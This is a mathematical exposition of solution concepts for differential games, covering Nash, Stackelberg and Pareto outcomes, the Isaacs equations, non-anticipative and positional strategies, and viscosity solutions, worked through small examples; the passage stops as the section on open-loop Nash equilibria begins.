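# Solution concepts for differential games, and why feedback Nash equilibria lead to ill-posed equations

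## What a differential game is and what counts as a solution

A differential game is a mathematical model of a contest in continuous time. A differential equation describes how a system changes under the combined actions of several players, each with a different goal. The classic example is a missile chasing an aircraft, and another is two firms competing for the same customers. The theory draws on game theory, where a player's best action depends on what the others do, and on optimal control, which studies how a single decision-maker should steer a system over time.

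Solving a control problem with a single decision-maker means finding the best control, but with several players it is much less clear what counts as a solution. Mathematicians have proposed several solution concepts, each with its own equations, and not all of these equations are well-posed. The difficulties are worst when the players observe the system as it evolves and do not cooperate. The usual solution concept in that case is the Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies. Outside special cases, an arbitrarily small change in the data can completely change the solution of its equations.

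### Origins

Rufus Isaacs developed the subject at the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly on military problems for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, Isaacs's colleagues were discussing how a missile should pursue an aircraft, and every steering rule they proposed failed against some evasive manoeuvre. Isaacs concluded that the question had no answer unless one also asked how the aircraft should evade. The first report, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), included a game in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot, while the pedestrian tries to hold out until rescue.

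Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, credits Isaacs with the name "differential games" and with independently discovering the optimality principle now named after Richard Bellman. Isaacs recalled hearing "Too hard" and "Not rigorous" from fellow mathematicians, and a journal rejected his 1951 work. Breitner notes in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* that the theory circulated only in internal RAND papers until Isaacs's book *Differential Games* came out in 1965.

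These early games were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. In *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, a plenary lecture given in Istanbul on 20 July 2026, Başar (2026) traced the study of nonzero-sum games to three papers. Two are by A. W. Starr and Y.-C. Ho, both from 1969, and deal with Nash equilibria. The third, Simaan and Cruz (1973), *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, deals with a leader who commits before a follower replies. Basar and Olsder (1980) trace that idea to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work in economics on static competition, and credit Simaan and Cruz and a 1972 paper by Chen and Cruz with bringing it into control theory.

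### The state equation and the payoffs

The state x(t) is the condition of the system at time t. It may be one number, such as a market share, or a list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles. A control u_i(t) is what player i does to the system at that moment. For two players the state obeys

dx/dt = f(t, x, u1, u2), x(0) = x0,

from time 0 to a final time T. Player i wants to maximise the payoff

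J_i = ψ_i(x(T)) − ∫ L_i(t, x, u1, u2) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to T. The function ψ_i is a terminal reward, which depends only on where the system ends up, and L_i is a running cost that accumulates along the way. Where a player receives income during the game, the income enters L_i with a minus sign.

Bressan, in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, a tutorial from 2011, gives an example with two firms that sell the same product and advertise against each other. Let x be firm 1's share of the market, so that firm 2 has 1 − x, and let u1 and u2 be their advertising efforts. Then

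dx/dt = (1 − x)u1 − x u2.

Firm 1's advertising works on the customers it does not yet have, a fraction 1 − x of the market, and firm 2's advertising works on firm 1's customers, a fraction x. Firm 1's payoff is

J1 = S1 x(T) + ∫ (a1 x − c1 u1²/2) dt.

Here a1 measures firm 1's earnings per unit of market share, c1 its cost of advertising, and S1 the value to the firm of a unit of market share at the end of the game. Firm 2's payoff has the same form, with 1 − x in place of x and its own constants. The cost is quadratic in advertising effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

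Firm 1 would do best if it advertised and firm 2 never did, and firm 2 would do best if the roles were reversed. No outcome is best for both firms, so the game has no "optimal" outcome in the sense that a problem with one decision-maker does. An outcome can only be reasonable in some particular sense, and according to Bressan, which sense fits depends on the information the players have and their ability to cooperate.

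### Best reply, Nash, Stackelberg and Pareto

The main senses of "solution" are easiest to see in a static game, where each player chooses only once. Suppose two firms, A and B, choose outputs a and b, produce them at no cost, and sell everything at the price 1 − a − b. Their profits are a(1 − a − b) and b(1 − a − b). This is a version of the duopoly that Antoine Augustin Cournot studied in 1838.

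A player's best reply is the choice that maximises their payoff when the other player's choice is fixed. If B produces b, A's profit is largest where its derivative 1 − 2a − b is zero, so A's best reply is a = (1 − b)/2. By symmetry, B's best reply to a is b = (1 − a)/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. Solving the two best-reply equations gives a = b = 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

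A Stackelberg equilibrium arises when one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, replies optimally. If A leads, it knows that B will reply to an output of a with (1 − a)/2, which gives A a profit of a(1 − a)/2. This profit is largest at a = 1/2, and B replies with 1/4. The leader earns 1/8, more than at the Nash equilibrium, and the follower earns only 1/16. This outcome depends on A's commitment, because once B has settled on 1/4, A would rather cut its output to 3/8 and earn 9/64 instead of 8/64. If B had foreseen that cut, it would have produced more. When the follower has several equally good replies, the definition needs another rule. Bressan assumes that the follower picks the one the leader likes best, whereas in Başar (2024), *Dynamic Games with Networked Players and Learning Algorithms*, the leader prepares for the reply that is worst for it.

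A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which no player can do better without another doing worse. The joint profit (a + b)(1 − a − b) is largest when total output is 1/2, and every way of sharing that total between the firms is Pareto optimal. If they share it equally, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8.

| Outcome | a | b | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
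| Stackelberg, A leads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Pareto, equal shares | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Both firms prefer the equal-shares outcome to the Nash equilibrium, but they cannot sustain it without an agreement. If B produces 1/4, A's best reply is 3/8, which raises A's profit from 1/8 to 9/64 and lowers B's to 3/32. The Stackelberg outcome is not Pareto optimal either, because moving from it to equal shares doubles the follower's profit without changing the leader's.

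The output game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but other games can have more than one or none. Bressan gives a payoff table with two, of which only one is Pareto optimal. For a game with none, suppose two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium exists when each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space, the payoffs are continuous, and each payoff is a concave function of that player's own choice. The output game meets these conditions once the outputs have an upper limit. Without convexity, an equilibrium still exists if the players can choose at random. In the coin game, each player shows heads half the time.

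### What the players know

In the output game a strategy is a number, but in continuous time it must specify what the player does at every moment, based on what the player can observe by then. Başar's 2024 tutorial describes this information structure as "who knows what, and when". Bressan assumes throughout that both players know the state equation, both payoffs, the starting state and the time. The strategies below differ in what other information a player can use. Even with the same state equation and payoffs, players with different information can reach quite different outcomes, so these strategies are not refinements of a single solution.

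An open-loop strategy u_i(t) is a plan fixed at the start that depends only on time. For example, a firm plays open-loop if it sets its advertising budget for the whole year in January and ignores later sales figures.

A feedback strategy is a rule u_i(t, x) that gives the control as a function of the time and the current state. With such a rule, the firm checks its market share every day and adjusts. An open-loop plan is generally optimal only for the starting state for which the player computed it, but we normally require a feedback rule to be optimal from every state and time at which play might begin.

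A memory strategy may depend on the whole past of the play, so a player can punish deviations. Suppose the two firms agree to advertise little, and each intends to start an expensive campaign as soon as it sees that the other has broken the agreement. Bressan shows how such threats can hold players to a Pareto optimum even if each learns of the other's actions only after a delay. The threats may not be credible, however, because the punishment may also hurt the player who carries it out. Memory can also give a game uncountably many Nash equilibria, as Başar stresses in the 2026 lecture.

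A non-anticipative strategy responds to the opponent's control using only its past and present values. Bernhard credits the idea to Roxin, to Varaiya, and to Elliott and Kalton. In many games the best feedback rule jumps as the state crosses some boundary, and with a discontinuous rule the state equation may have no solution or several. Non-anticipative strategies avoid this problem because they produce controls that are functions of time, and the usual assumptions on f then guarantee exactly one state path.

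The order of moves is separate from whether a strategy is a plan that depends only on time or a feedback rule. A Stackelberg leader, who moves first, can announce either, and the follower then faces an ordinary control problem with one decision-maker.

### The value function for one player

Everything else builds on the one-player problem, in which the player controls dx/dt = f(t, x, u) and maximises ψ(x(T)) − ∫ L(t, x, u) dt. The value function V(t, x) is the largest payoff the player can still obtain when the system is in state x at time t. It is defined for every starting point, even if the player cares about only one, and it turns the problem into a differential equation.

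The derivation begins by cutting the remaining time into a short piece, from t to t + h, and the rest. Whatever state the system has reached at time t + h, the best the player can get from there on is V at that state. Hence

V(t, x) = max { V(t + h, x(t + h)) − ∫ L ds },

where the integral covers only the short piece and the maximum is over what the player does during it. This is Bellman's principle, which Isaacs had called the "tenet of transition", and the method is called dynamic programming.

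Now let h be small. The player's control is close to some constant value w, the state moves to about x + h f(t, x, w), and the running cost is about h L(t, x, w). If V has derivatives, then

V(t + h, x + h f) ≈ V(t, x) + h (∂V/∂t + ∂V/∂x · f).

Putting this into Bellman's principle, subtracting V(t, x) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero leaves

∂V/∂t + max over w of { ∂V/∂x · f(t, x, w) − L(t, x, w) } = 0.

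This is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Its terminal condition is V(T, x) = ψ(x), because only the terminal reward remains at the final time. The derivative ∂V/∂x measures how much a small shift in the state is worth to the player, so maximizing over w balances the benefit of moving the state against the cost of moving it. The maximizing w, as a function of t and x, is the optimal feedback rule. Conversely, Bressan states the theorem that a continuously differentiable solution with this terminal condition must be the value function.

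Take a player who controls dx/dt = u until time 1 and pays x(1)²/2 plus the integral of u²/2. The terminal reward is −x²/2. The expression to maximise is w ∂V/∂x − w²/2, and its maximum is at w = ∂V/∂x, so the equation becomes

∂V/∂t + (∂V/∂x)²/2 = 0, V(1, x) = −x²/2.

Substituting V = −k(t) x²/2 reduces this to dk/dt = k² with k(1) = 1, so k = 1/(2 − t) and the optimal rule is u = −x/(2 − t). Starting from x(0) = 1, the control is constant at −1/2 and the state ends at 1/2. The total cost is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, compared with 1/2 if u = 0 throughout.

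A player who had planned "u = −1/2 throughout" would have done equally well, as a plan and a feedback rule are equivalent when there is one player and no disturbances. In a game they are no longer equivalent, because an opponent who follows a feedback rule, unlike one with a fixed plan, will react when a player moves the state somewhere new.

Value functions are not always smooth. Suppose a player can move the state in either direction at speed at most 1 and receives |x(T)| at the end. Then V(t, x) = |x| + T − t, which has a kink at x = 0, where going left and going right are equally good. V has no x-derivative at the kink, so it cannot satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there in the ordinary sense. Viscosity solutions are generalised solutions that can have kinks, and a single Hamilton-Jacobi equation has a unique solution of this kind.

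### Solving backward, and well-posed problems

One solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation backward from the terminal condition V(T, x) = ψ(x), although the game itself runs forward. One computes V slightly before T from V at T, then repeats this step down to time 0. The terminal reward ψ therefore plays the role that starting values play in most physics problems, and it is the first piece of data to vary when testing how sensitive the solution is to the data.

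A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes little when the data change little. Otherwise it is ill-posed. The last requirement matters in practice because nobody knows the constants in the advertising game exactly. If a tiny error in them could produce an entirely different forecast, the forecast would be unreliable, so Bressan counts this robustness among the key features of a good model.

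With one player, the third requirement is easy to check for changes in the terminal reward. If ψ changes by at most 0.01 at every x, for example, then the payoff of each control changes by at most 0.01, and so does the value function, which is the largest of those payoffs.

This argument needs a single maximum over a set of payoffs that the change in ψ barely affects. A Nash equilibrium between two players is not such a maximum. A small change in player 1's reward can alter player 1's strategy, which changes player 2's control problem and strategy, and player 1 must then respond. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation for each player's value function therefore contains the other player's control. Nothing in the one-player argument limits how far these adjustments can go.

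### Two games to carry through

We will compare the solution concepts using two small games. In both, the state x is one-dimensional and follows dx/dt = u1 + u2, so its rate of change is the sum of the two players' controls.

In the steering game the state starts at x(0) = 1 and the final time is 1. Player i's payoff is minus the sum of x(1)²/2 and the integral of u_i²/2. Both players want the state to finish near zero, but each is penalized only for their own effort, so each would prefer that the other move the state. If player 2 does nothing, player 1's best reply is to bring the state down to 1/2, which gives player 1 a payoff of −1/4. Player 2 gets −1/8, because player 2 is penalized only for the distance that remains.

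In the tug-of-war game, player 1 receives x(T) and player 2 receives −x(T), and each again loses the integral of u_i²/2 for effort. The terminal rewards cancel but the effort terms do not, so the game as stated is not quite zero-sum. If the players pull equally hard in opposite directions, the state does not move and both lose the effort term.

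## Zero-sum games: non-anticipative strategies and the value

The tug-of-war game becomes zero-sum if each player also receives whatever the other spends on effort. Player 1 then gets x(T) minus player 1's effort cost plus player 2's, and player 2 gets exactly the negative of that. One payoff is therefore enough to describe a zero-sum game:

J = ψ(x(T)) − ∫ L(t, x, u, v) dt.

The maximiser chooses the control u to make J large, and the minimiser chooses v to make it small. The value of the game at a starting point, if it exists, is the number that the maximiser can secure, or come as close to as desired, and that the minimiser can stop the maximiser from exceeding. A large class of games has a value, and it changes little when the data change little. Proving this required a workable definition of a strategy.

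### Who reacts to whom

In a static zero-sum game the result can depend on who commits first. If the maximiser commits to a choice a, the minimiser answers with the b that makes the payoff smallest, so the maximiser can secure the lower value, max over a of min over b. If the minimiser commits first, the result is the upper value, min over b of max over a. The upper value is at least as large as the lower value, because knowing the opponent's choice cannot hurt a player. In the coin game, with a stake of 1, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1.

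The two values can also coincide, in which case the game has a value. In an example from Bardi's *Notes of the course "Differential Equations"* (2023), one player cuts a cake, either almost in half or into two thirds and one third, and the other picks a piece. Whichever player commits first, the cutter does best to cut almost in half and ends up with slightly less than half.

In continuous time both players act at every instant, and there is no next instant at which one could respond to the other. It is therefore unclear whether the minimiser knows u(t) when choosing v(t).

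The best feedback rules are often discontinuous, as the first section noted, so having each player look only at the state does not settle the question. Suppose the minimiser alone controls dx/dt = v, with v between −1 and 1, and the payoff is |x(T)|. The obvious rule is to move left when x ≥ 0 and right when x < 0. No path starting at x = 0 obeys this rule, because the state must move left at once but must move right as soon as x < 0. If a maximiser with the same control and payoff moves right when x ≥ 0 and left when x < 0, both x = t and x = −t satisfy the state equation from x = 0 at all times after the start, and the rule does not determine which occurs.

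One remedy is to allow only rules that produce exactly one path from every starting point. Bardi calls such rules admissible. But two rules can each be admissible against a fixed opponent and fail to be admissible together, so the deviations open to one player would depend on the rule the other had chosen. Bernhard considers closed-loop strategies, in which players react to what happens, essential to pursuit problems but difficult to define exactly.

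### The Elliott-Kalton definition

Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton avoided these difficulties by treating the two players differently. One player chooses a control, which is a function of time. The other chooses a strategy, which assigns a reply to every control the opponent might use. Their announcement, *Values in differential games* (1972), appeared in the same year as a longer memoir on the existence of the value.

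Formally, a strategy for the minimiser is a map β that turns each control u on the interval [t, T] into a control β[u] on the same interval. It is non-anticipative if the following holds for every time s between t and T and every two controls u and û:

if u = û almost everywhere on [t, s], then β[u] = β[û] almost everywhere on [t, s].

"Almost everywhere" means that the controls may differ on a set of times of total length zero, which does not affect the state's path. The minimiser must reply in the same way to two opposing controls that it cannot yet tell apart. A strategy α for the maximiser, which turns each v into a control α[v], is defined in the same way, with the players' roles swapped.

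Following a fixed plan regardless of what the opponent does is a non-anticipative strategy, and so is copying the opponent's current control, β[u](s) = u(s). A feedback rule also defines one if the state equation has exactly one solution for every opposing control. The rule β[u](s) = u(s + 0.1) is not allowed, because two controls that agree up to time s but differ just afterwards would produce different replies before s.

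Since β[u] is always a function of time, the state follows exactly one path, however irregularly β depends on u.

### The lower and the upper value

With these strategies there are two ways to set up the game from time t and state x, according to which player holds the strategy. They give the lower value V⁻ and the upper value V⁺:

V⁻(t, x) = inf over β of sup over u of J(u, β[u]),

V⁺(t, x) = sup over α of inf over v of J(α[v], v).

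Here inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, or the limits that the players can approach when no best choice exists. In V⁻ the minimiser has the informational advantage, because it sees the opponent's current control and replies to it. In V⁺ the maximiser has this advantage.

The "inf" comes before the "sup" here, although the static lower value is a max-min, because choosing a reply rule that works against every u amounts to moving second. In a static game, the best rule picks the best b for each a. Lions and Souganidis (1984), in *Differential Games, Optimal Control and Directional Derivatives of Viscosity Solutions*, use U for the lower value and V for the upper one, while Bardi does the reverse.

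If V⁻ = V⁺, the game has a value. Bardi remarks that any more realistic notion of value, in which neither player sees the other's current control, lies between V⁻ and V⁺. When these are equal, seeing the opponent's current control gives no advantage, and all reasonable definitions of the value agree.

They do not always coincide. Let

dx/dt = |u − v|,

with both controls between −1 and 1, and let the payoff be x(T). The state can never decrease. The minimiser wants the two controls to match and the maximiser wants them to differ, so the players are in effect playing a coin game at every instant. Bardi's notes give a close relative of this example, due to Berkovitz, with the squared difference and controls that can only be 0 or 1.

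Suppose first that v may respond to u. The minimiser copies the maximiser, so u − v is always zero and the state does not move. Hence V⁻ = x.

Now suppose that u may respond to v. The maximiser plays 1 whenever v ≤ 0 and −1 whenever v > 0. Then u and v differ by at least 1 at every instant, so x(T) is at least x + (T − t). If the minimiser plays v = 0 throughout, the maximiser can do no better, because |u| never exceeds 1. Hence V⁺ = x + (T − t).

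With x = 1 and one unit of time left, the lower value is 1 and the upper value is 2. The players and the payoff are the same in both cases, and the values differ only because of which player sees the other's current control.

### The Isaacs condition

The one-player Hamilton-Jacobi equation contains the maximum over w of p f(t, x, w) − L(t, x, w), where p stands for the slope ∂V/∂x. With two players, the corresponding expression is p f(t, x, u, v) − L(t, x, u, v), and one player maximises it while the other minimises it. This is a small static game for each t, x and p, and it has its own lower and upper values:

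H⁻(t, x, p) = max over u of min over v of { p f − L },

H⁺(t, x, p) = min over v of max over u of { p f − L }.

The Isaacs condition is that H⁻ = H⁺ for all t, x and p. It depends only on f and L, not on the terminal reward.

In the example the expression is p|u − v|. When p > 0, the minimiser can match any u, so H⁻ = 0. If the minimiser has to commit first, the best choice is v = 0, and the maximiser then gets p by playing 1 or −1, so H⁺ = p. When p < 0 the roles are reversed, so H⁻ = p and H⁺ = 0. The condition therefore fails for every p except zero.

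It holds whenever the dynamics and the costs separate, that is, when f = f1(t, x, u) + f2(t, x, v) and L = L1(t, x, u) + L2(t, x, v). The expression then splits into

{ p f1 − L1 } + { p f2 − L2 },

where only the maximiser influences the first bracket and only the minimiser the second. Each player's best choice does not depend on the other's, so it makes no difference who commits first. Games in which each player steers their own vehicle are of this kind, as long as the running cost separates too.

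Isaacs' condition, H⁻ = H⁺, can hold even when the players' controls do not separate. For example, if dx/dt = uv, with both controls in [−1, 1] and no running cost, either player can hold the product at zero by choosing zero, so H⁻ and H⁺ are both zero.

Where the condition fails, the players can restore a value by randomising, as in the coin game. Bardi lets each player choose a probability distribution over controls at every instant, and the state moves at the average speed. Since this average depends linearly on each distribution, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that max-min equals min-max. In Berkovitz's version, both players mix evenly between 0 and 1 and the state moves at speed 1/2. With x(T) as the payoff, the value is x + (T − t)/2, halfway between the lower and upper values. With controls anywhere in [−1, 1], the value with randomisation equals the upper value, x + (T −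 t), because a maximiser who mixes evenly between −1 and 1 obtains an average |u − v| of exactly 1 against every v.

### One equation for each value

Dynamic programming still works with two players. For the lower value and a short time h,

V⁻(t, x) = inf over β of sup over u of { V⁻(t + h, x(t + h)) − ∫ L ds },

where the integral runs from t to t + h. To prove this, Bardi joins strategies together. The minimiser plays a nearly optimal strategy up to t + h, notes the state z that the game has reached, and switches to a strategy that is nearly optimal from z. The combined strategy is non-anticipative because z depends only on what has already happened.

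Over a short enough interval, t, x and the slope p hardly change, so the players are nearly playing the static game with payoff p f − L. A minimiser with a non-anticipative strategy can answer each current u with the best v against it, and the maximiser therefore gets max over u of min over v. That is why H⁻ belongs to the lower value and H⁺ to the upper one. The resulting equations are

∂V⁻/∂t + H⁻(t, x, ∂V⁻/∂x) = 0 and ∂V⁺/∂t + H⁺(t, x, ∂V⁺/∂x) = 0,

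both with the terminal condition V(T, x) = ψ(x). They are the Isaacs equations, and they are Hamilton-Jacobi equations with a max-min or a min-max in place of a maximum.

In the example, V⁻ = x has time derivative 0 and slope 1, and H⁻ = 0 at p = 1. V⁺ = x + (T − t) has time derivative −1 and slope 1, and H⁺ = 1 at p = 1. Each function therefore satisfies its own equation but not the other's.

As with one player, the value functions often have kinks, and the equations then need viscosity solutions, which Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in the early 1980s. It is not enough to ask that a function satisfy the equation wherever it has derivatives. Suppose a single player can move the state at speed at most 1, and the terminal reward is zero everywhere. The equation is ∂V/∂t + |∂V/∂x| = 0, and the value function is obviously V = 0. But the tent-shaped function

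w = max { 0, T − t − |x| }

also vanishes at time T, and it satisfies the equation everywhere except on its kinks.

The definition of a viscosity solution excludes the tent by testing a function against smooth functions that touch it. A smooth function φ touches w from above at a point if φ = w there and φ ≥ w nearby, and from below if φ ≤ w nearby. A continuous function w is a viscosity solution if, at every point before time T,

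∂φ/∂t + H(t, x, ∂φ/∂x) ≥ 0 for every smooth φ that touches w from above, and

∂φ/∂t + H(t, x, ∂φ/∂x) ≤ 0 for every smooth φ that touches w from below.

A function that meets the requirement from above is a subsolution, and one that meets the requirement from below is a supersolution. The tent is not a subsolution, because the smooth function φ = T − t touches it from above at its ridge, x = 0, and has ∂φ/∂t + |∂φ/∂x| = −1. The function V = |x| + T − t from the first section meets both requirements. No smooth function can touch V from above at its upward-opening kink, and any smooth function φ that touches it from below there has time derivative −1 and a slope between −1 and 1, so ∂φ/∂t + |∂φ/∂x| is never positive.

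Lions and Souganidis credit Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis with the theorem, published in 1984, that characterizes the Elliott-Kalton values as viscosity solutions. In the version Bardi proves, the control sets are compact (closed and bounded, if the controls are lists of numbers), and f, L and ψ are continuous and bounded and change with x at a bounded rate. Under these assumptions, the upper value is the unique bounded and continuous viscosity solution of the equation with H⁺, and the lower value is the unique such solution of the equation with H⁻. If the Isaacs condition holds, the two equations are identical, so the upper and lower values are equal and the game has a value.

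The zero-sum tug-of-war game lies outside these assumptions, because neither effort nor the terminal reward has a bound, but its equation has a smooth solution. The expression to consider is

p(u + v) − u²/2 + v²/2.

The maximiser chooses u = p and the minimiser chooses v = −p, which makes the whole expression zero. The equation reduces to ∂V/∂t = 0, and since the terminal reward is x, the value is V(t, x) = x. Then p = 1, so the players choose u = 1 and v = −1, the state does not move, and the effort terms cancel. The maximiser cannot do better against v = −1, because any other control u gives x(0) minus the integral of (u − 1)²/2. The same calculation with the signs reversed shows that the minimiser cannot do better against u = 1.

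Bardi also makes the advertising game zero-sum, by letting each firm maximise the difference between its own profit and its rival's. This changes the firms' aims, since each now cares as much about the rival's losses as about its own gains. Let the cost of advertising effort be u²/2 for firm 1 and v²/2 for firm 2, let r be the sum of the two firms' earnings per unit of market share, and let R be the sum of their terminal rewards per unit. Up to a term that neither firm can influence, the value has the form c(t) + K(t)x, where

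dK/dt = K² − r, K(T) = R.

Firm 1 advertises with effort (1 − x)K and firm 2 with effort xK, so each spends in proportion to the customers it does not have. If r = R = 1, then K = 1 throughout. Firm 1's market share x then follows dx/dt = (1 − x)² − x² = 1 − 2x and converges to one half from any starting point.

### Comparison, uniqueness and stability

The uniqueness part of the theorem relies on the comparison principle. If w1 is a subsolution and w2 a supersolution of the same equation, and w1 ≤ w2 at time T, then w1 ≤ w2 at all earlier times.

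For smooth functions, one can see why by following the largest gap w1 − w2 over all states, backward from time T. At the state where the gap is largest, w1 and w2 have the same slope p, so the same number H(t, x, p) appears in both inequalities. Subtracting them cancels it and leaves

∂(w1 − w2)/∂t ≥ 0.

The gap therefore cannot grow as time runs backward, and since it is nowhere positive at time T, it is never positive. Where the functions have kinks, the proof instead uses the slopes of smooth functions that touch them. It also needs bounds on how fast H changes with x and p, which follow from the assumptions on f and L.

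Uniqueness follows because any two viscosity solutions with the same terminal condition are each both a subsolution and a supersolution, so each is at most as large as the other.

The principle also implies that V⁻ ≤ V⁺, which does not follow directly from the definitions of the two values. Since H⁻ ≤ H⁺, the lower value V⁻ is a subsolution of the equation for the upper value V⁺, and both equal ψ at time T.

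Proving continuous dependence on the data takes only slightly more work. Suppose two terminal rewards differ by at most ε at every state, and let w1 and w2 be the corresponding solutions. The function w2 + ε solves the same equation as w2, because adding a constant does not change any derivative, and at time T it is at least as large as w1. So w1 ≤ w2 + ε, and by symmetry the solutions differ by at most ε. If the running costs also differ, by at most δ, then w2 + ε + δ(T − t) is a supersolution of the equation for w1, and the solutions differ by at most ε + δ(T − t). These bounds are the same as for a single player, even though the value of a game is not a maximum over a set of payoffs.

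All of this depends on having one unknown function. If the players have separate payoffs, the equation for V1 contains the slopes of both V1 and V2. At the state where two candidates for V1 are furthest apart, their slopes agree, but the slopes of the corresponding candidates for V2 generally do not, so the Hamiltonian terms do not cancel and the gap can grow. This problem does not arise in a zero-sum game, even when it is written as two equations, because V2 = −V1 and the slope of V1 therefore determines the slope of V2.

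### Strategies with a small delay

The Elliott-Kalton definition gives only one player a strategy at a time. If both players use non-anticipative strategies, the controls must satisfy both u = α[v] and v = β[u], which may be impossible. In the game dx/dt = |u − v|, the minimiser's best strategy is to copy u, and the maximiser's is to play 1 when v ≤ 0 and −1 when v > 0. No pair of controls satisfies both rules. If both players copy each other, every pair with u = v satisfies both rules, so the strategies do not determine the controls.

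A small delay removes the problem. Elliott and Kalton had already used delays in defining the values of a game, in *Cauchy problems for certain Isaacs-Bellman equations and games of survival* (1974), and Pierre Cardaliaguet and co-authors later developed the version now in use. As Wu (2025), in *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition*, states it, a non-anticipative strategy with delay is a map α for which there is some τ > 0 such that, for every t,

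if v1 = v2 almost everywhere on [0, t], then α[v1] = α[v2] almost everywhere on [0, t + τ].

The player now reacts only after a delay τ > 0, which can be as short as the player likes. Any two such strategies determine exactly one pair of controls. During the first τ units, where τ is the shorter of the two delays, neither player can react, so both controls are fixed in advance. These controls determine both players' moves during the next τ units, and so on until the end of the game.

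Both players can then choose strategies, which gives a payoff J(α, β) as in an ordinary static game. Under the Isaacs condition, sup over α of inf over β equals inf over β of sup over α. Without the condition, the gap remains however short the delays are, because a player who knows the other's strategy can predict the other's current control despite the delay. In the game dx/dt = |u − v|, suppose the maximiser's strategy α is known and has delay τ. The minimiser can work out the maximiser's opening moves and match them, then work out and match the moves that follow from this. The state never moves, so the result is the lower value, x. If the minimiser's strategy is known instead, the maximiser can predict v in the same way and keep the controls at least 1 apart, which gives x + (T − t).

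Delayed strategies also matter in games with random noise. In *Some Recent Aspects of Differential Game Theory*, Buckdahn, Cardaliaguet and Quincampoix (2010) object to having one player choose a strategy and the other a control in these games, because the player with the strategy would have to know what the opponent would do under every possible course of the noise. They argue that it is more natural for players to respond to the control the opponent has actually played. Outside zero-sum games, strategies that depend on the opponent's past controls lead to the equilibria with threats mentioned under memory strategies in the first section.

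### Positional strategies

In the Soviet Union, Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin instead kept feedback rules, including discontinuous ones. In their positional strategies, a player observes the state only at times t0 < t1 < t2 < ... and holds the control that the rule gives for the observed state until the next observation. Because the control is constant between observations, the state equation has a solution whatever the rule. The payoff that a rule guarantees is the limit of the payoffs it guarantees under this scheme as the time between observations shrinks to zero.

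Suppose the minimiser moves left when x ≥ 0 and right when x < 0, but observes the state only every h units of time. Starting from x = 0, the state moves back and forth between 0 and −h. As h shrinks, the path converges to x = 0, which is what the minimiser wanted. This limit is a sensible solution for a rule that has none in the ordinary sense.

Where the value function has a kink, it has no slope p to put into the Hamiltonian, so a player needs another way to find the rule. In Krasovskii's method, the minimiser finds the point z with the lowest value within a small distance of the current state x, then plays the control that pushes the state most strongly from x towards z, assuming the maximiser opposes this as strongly as possible. The difference x − z replaces the missing slope.

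Under the Isaacs condition, positional strategies give the same value as Elliott-Kalton strategies. Krasovskii and Subbotin did not start from a partial differential equation, however. According to *Viscosity solutions and programmed iteration method for Isaacs equation*, they characterised the value through conditions of stability, which Subbotin later rewrote as inequalities for directional derivatives. This led to the theory of minimax solutions. For an equation ∂V/∂t + H(t, x, ∂V/∂x) = 0, a continuous function V with the right terminal condition is a minimax solution if, for every starting point (t0, x0) and every fixed slope z, there is a path x(t) with bounded speed along which

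V(t0, x0) = V(t, x(t)) + ∫ { H(s, x, z) − z · dx/ds } ds

at every later time t, where the integral runs from t0 to t. The definition involves no derivatives of V, so it makes sense for functions with kinks. Lions and Souganidis proved in 1984 that Subbotin's conditions on directional derivatives are equivalent to being a viscosity solution. The two schools had therefore arrived at the same function from different definitions of a strategy.

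### State constraints, memory and hidden states

The basic theorem assumes that the state is unconstrained. In many pursuit problems, players must stay within walls, which limits the controls they can use in some places. Nearby starting points may then allow quite different paths, and the value function need not be continuous. Buckdahn and colleagues report that the existence of a value for a general class of such games remained open for a long time. The game has a value when each player controls a separate part of the state and is responsible for keeping it within bounds. This value is the smallest supersolution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation with a discontinuous Hamiltonian.

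The theory also covers systems with memory. *Viscosity and minimax solutions for path-dependent Hamilton–Jacobi equations in infinite dimensions* (Bayraktar, Gomoyunov and Keller, 2025) studies games in which the state's rate of change depends on its whole past path, as it does when an action takes effect only after a delay. The value is therefore a function of time and the entire path so far. The state can also be infinite-dimensional, such as the temperature at every point of a body. The paper proves that viscosity and minimax solutions are equivalent in this setting too, and that under the Isaacs condition the game has a value both in non-anticipative strategies and in feedback strategies of the Krasovskii-Subbotin type.

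In Wu's 2025 game, the starting state is random and neither player knows it. Both players see all the controls, and a public signal reveals the state as soon as one of its coordinates reaches a given level. Until then, the players can rule out any starting state that would already have triggered the signal. Wu uses strategies with delay that may also depend on the signal, and proves that the game has a value. The proof requires a stronger form of the Isaacs condition. A player who does not know the state must choose one control for all the states that are still possible, so max-min must equal min-max for averages of p f − L over those states, with a different slope p allowed at each state.

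Mathematicians also start from an equation and construct a game whose value solves it. In *Stochastic homogenization of HJ equations*, Davini, Saona and Ziliotto (2026) do this for Hamilton-Jacobi equations whose coefficients vary randomly on a small scale. By studying how players fare in these games, they prove that for a class of Hamiltonians with a max-min form the solutions approach those of a simpler equation without the small-scale variation, and they estimate how fast this happens.

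## Open-loop Nash equilibria: plans fixed at the start

When the payoffs are not exact opposites, the players' reactions to each other become the main difficulty. The simplest model leaves reactions out by allowing only open-loop plans u_i(t). Bressan uses this model for players who cannot observe the state or each other's controls after the start.

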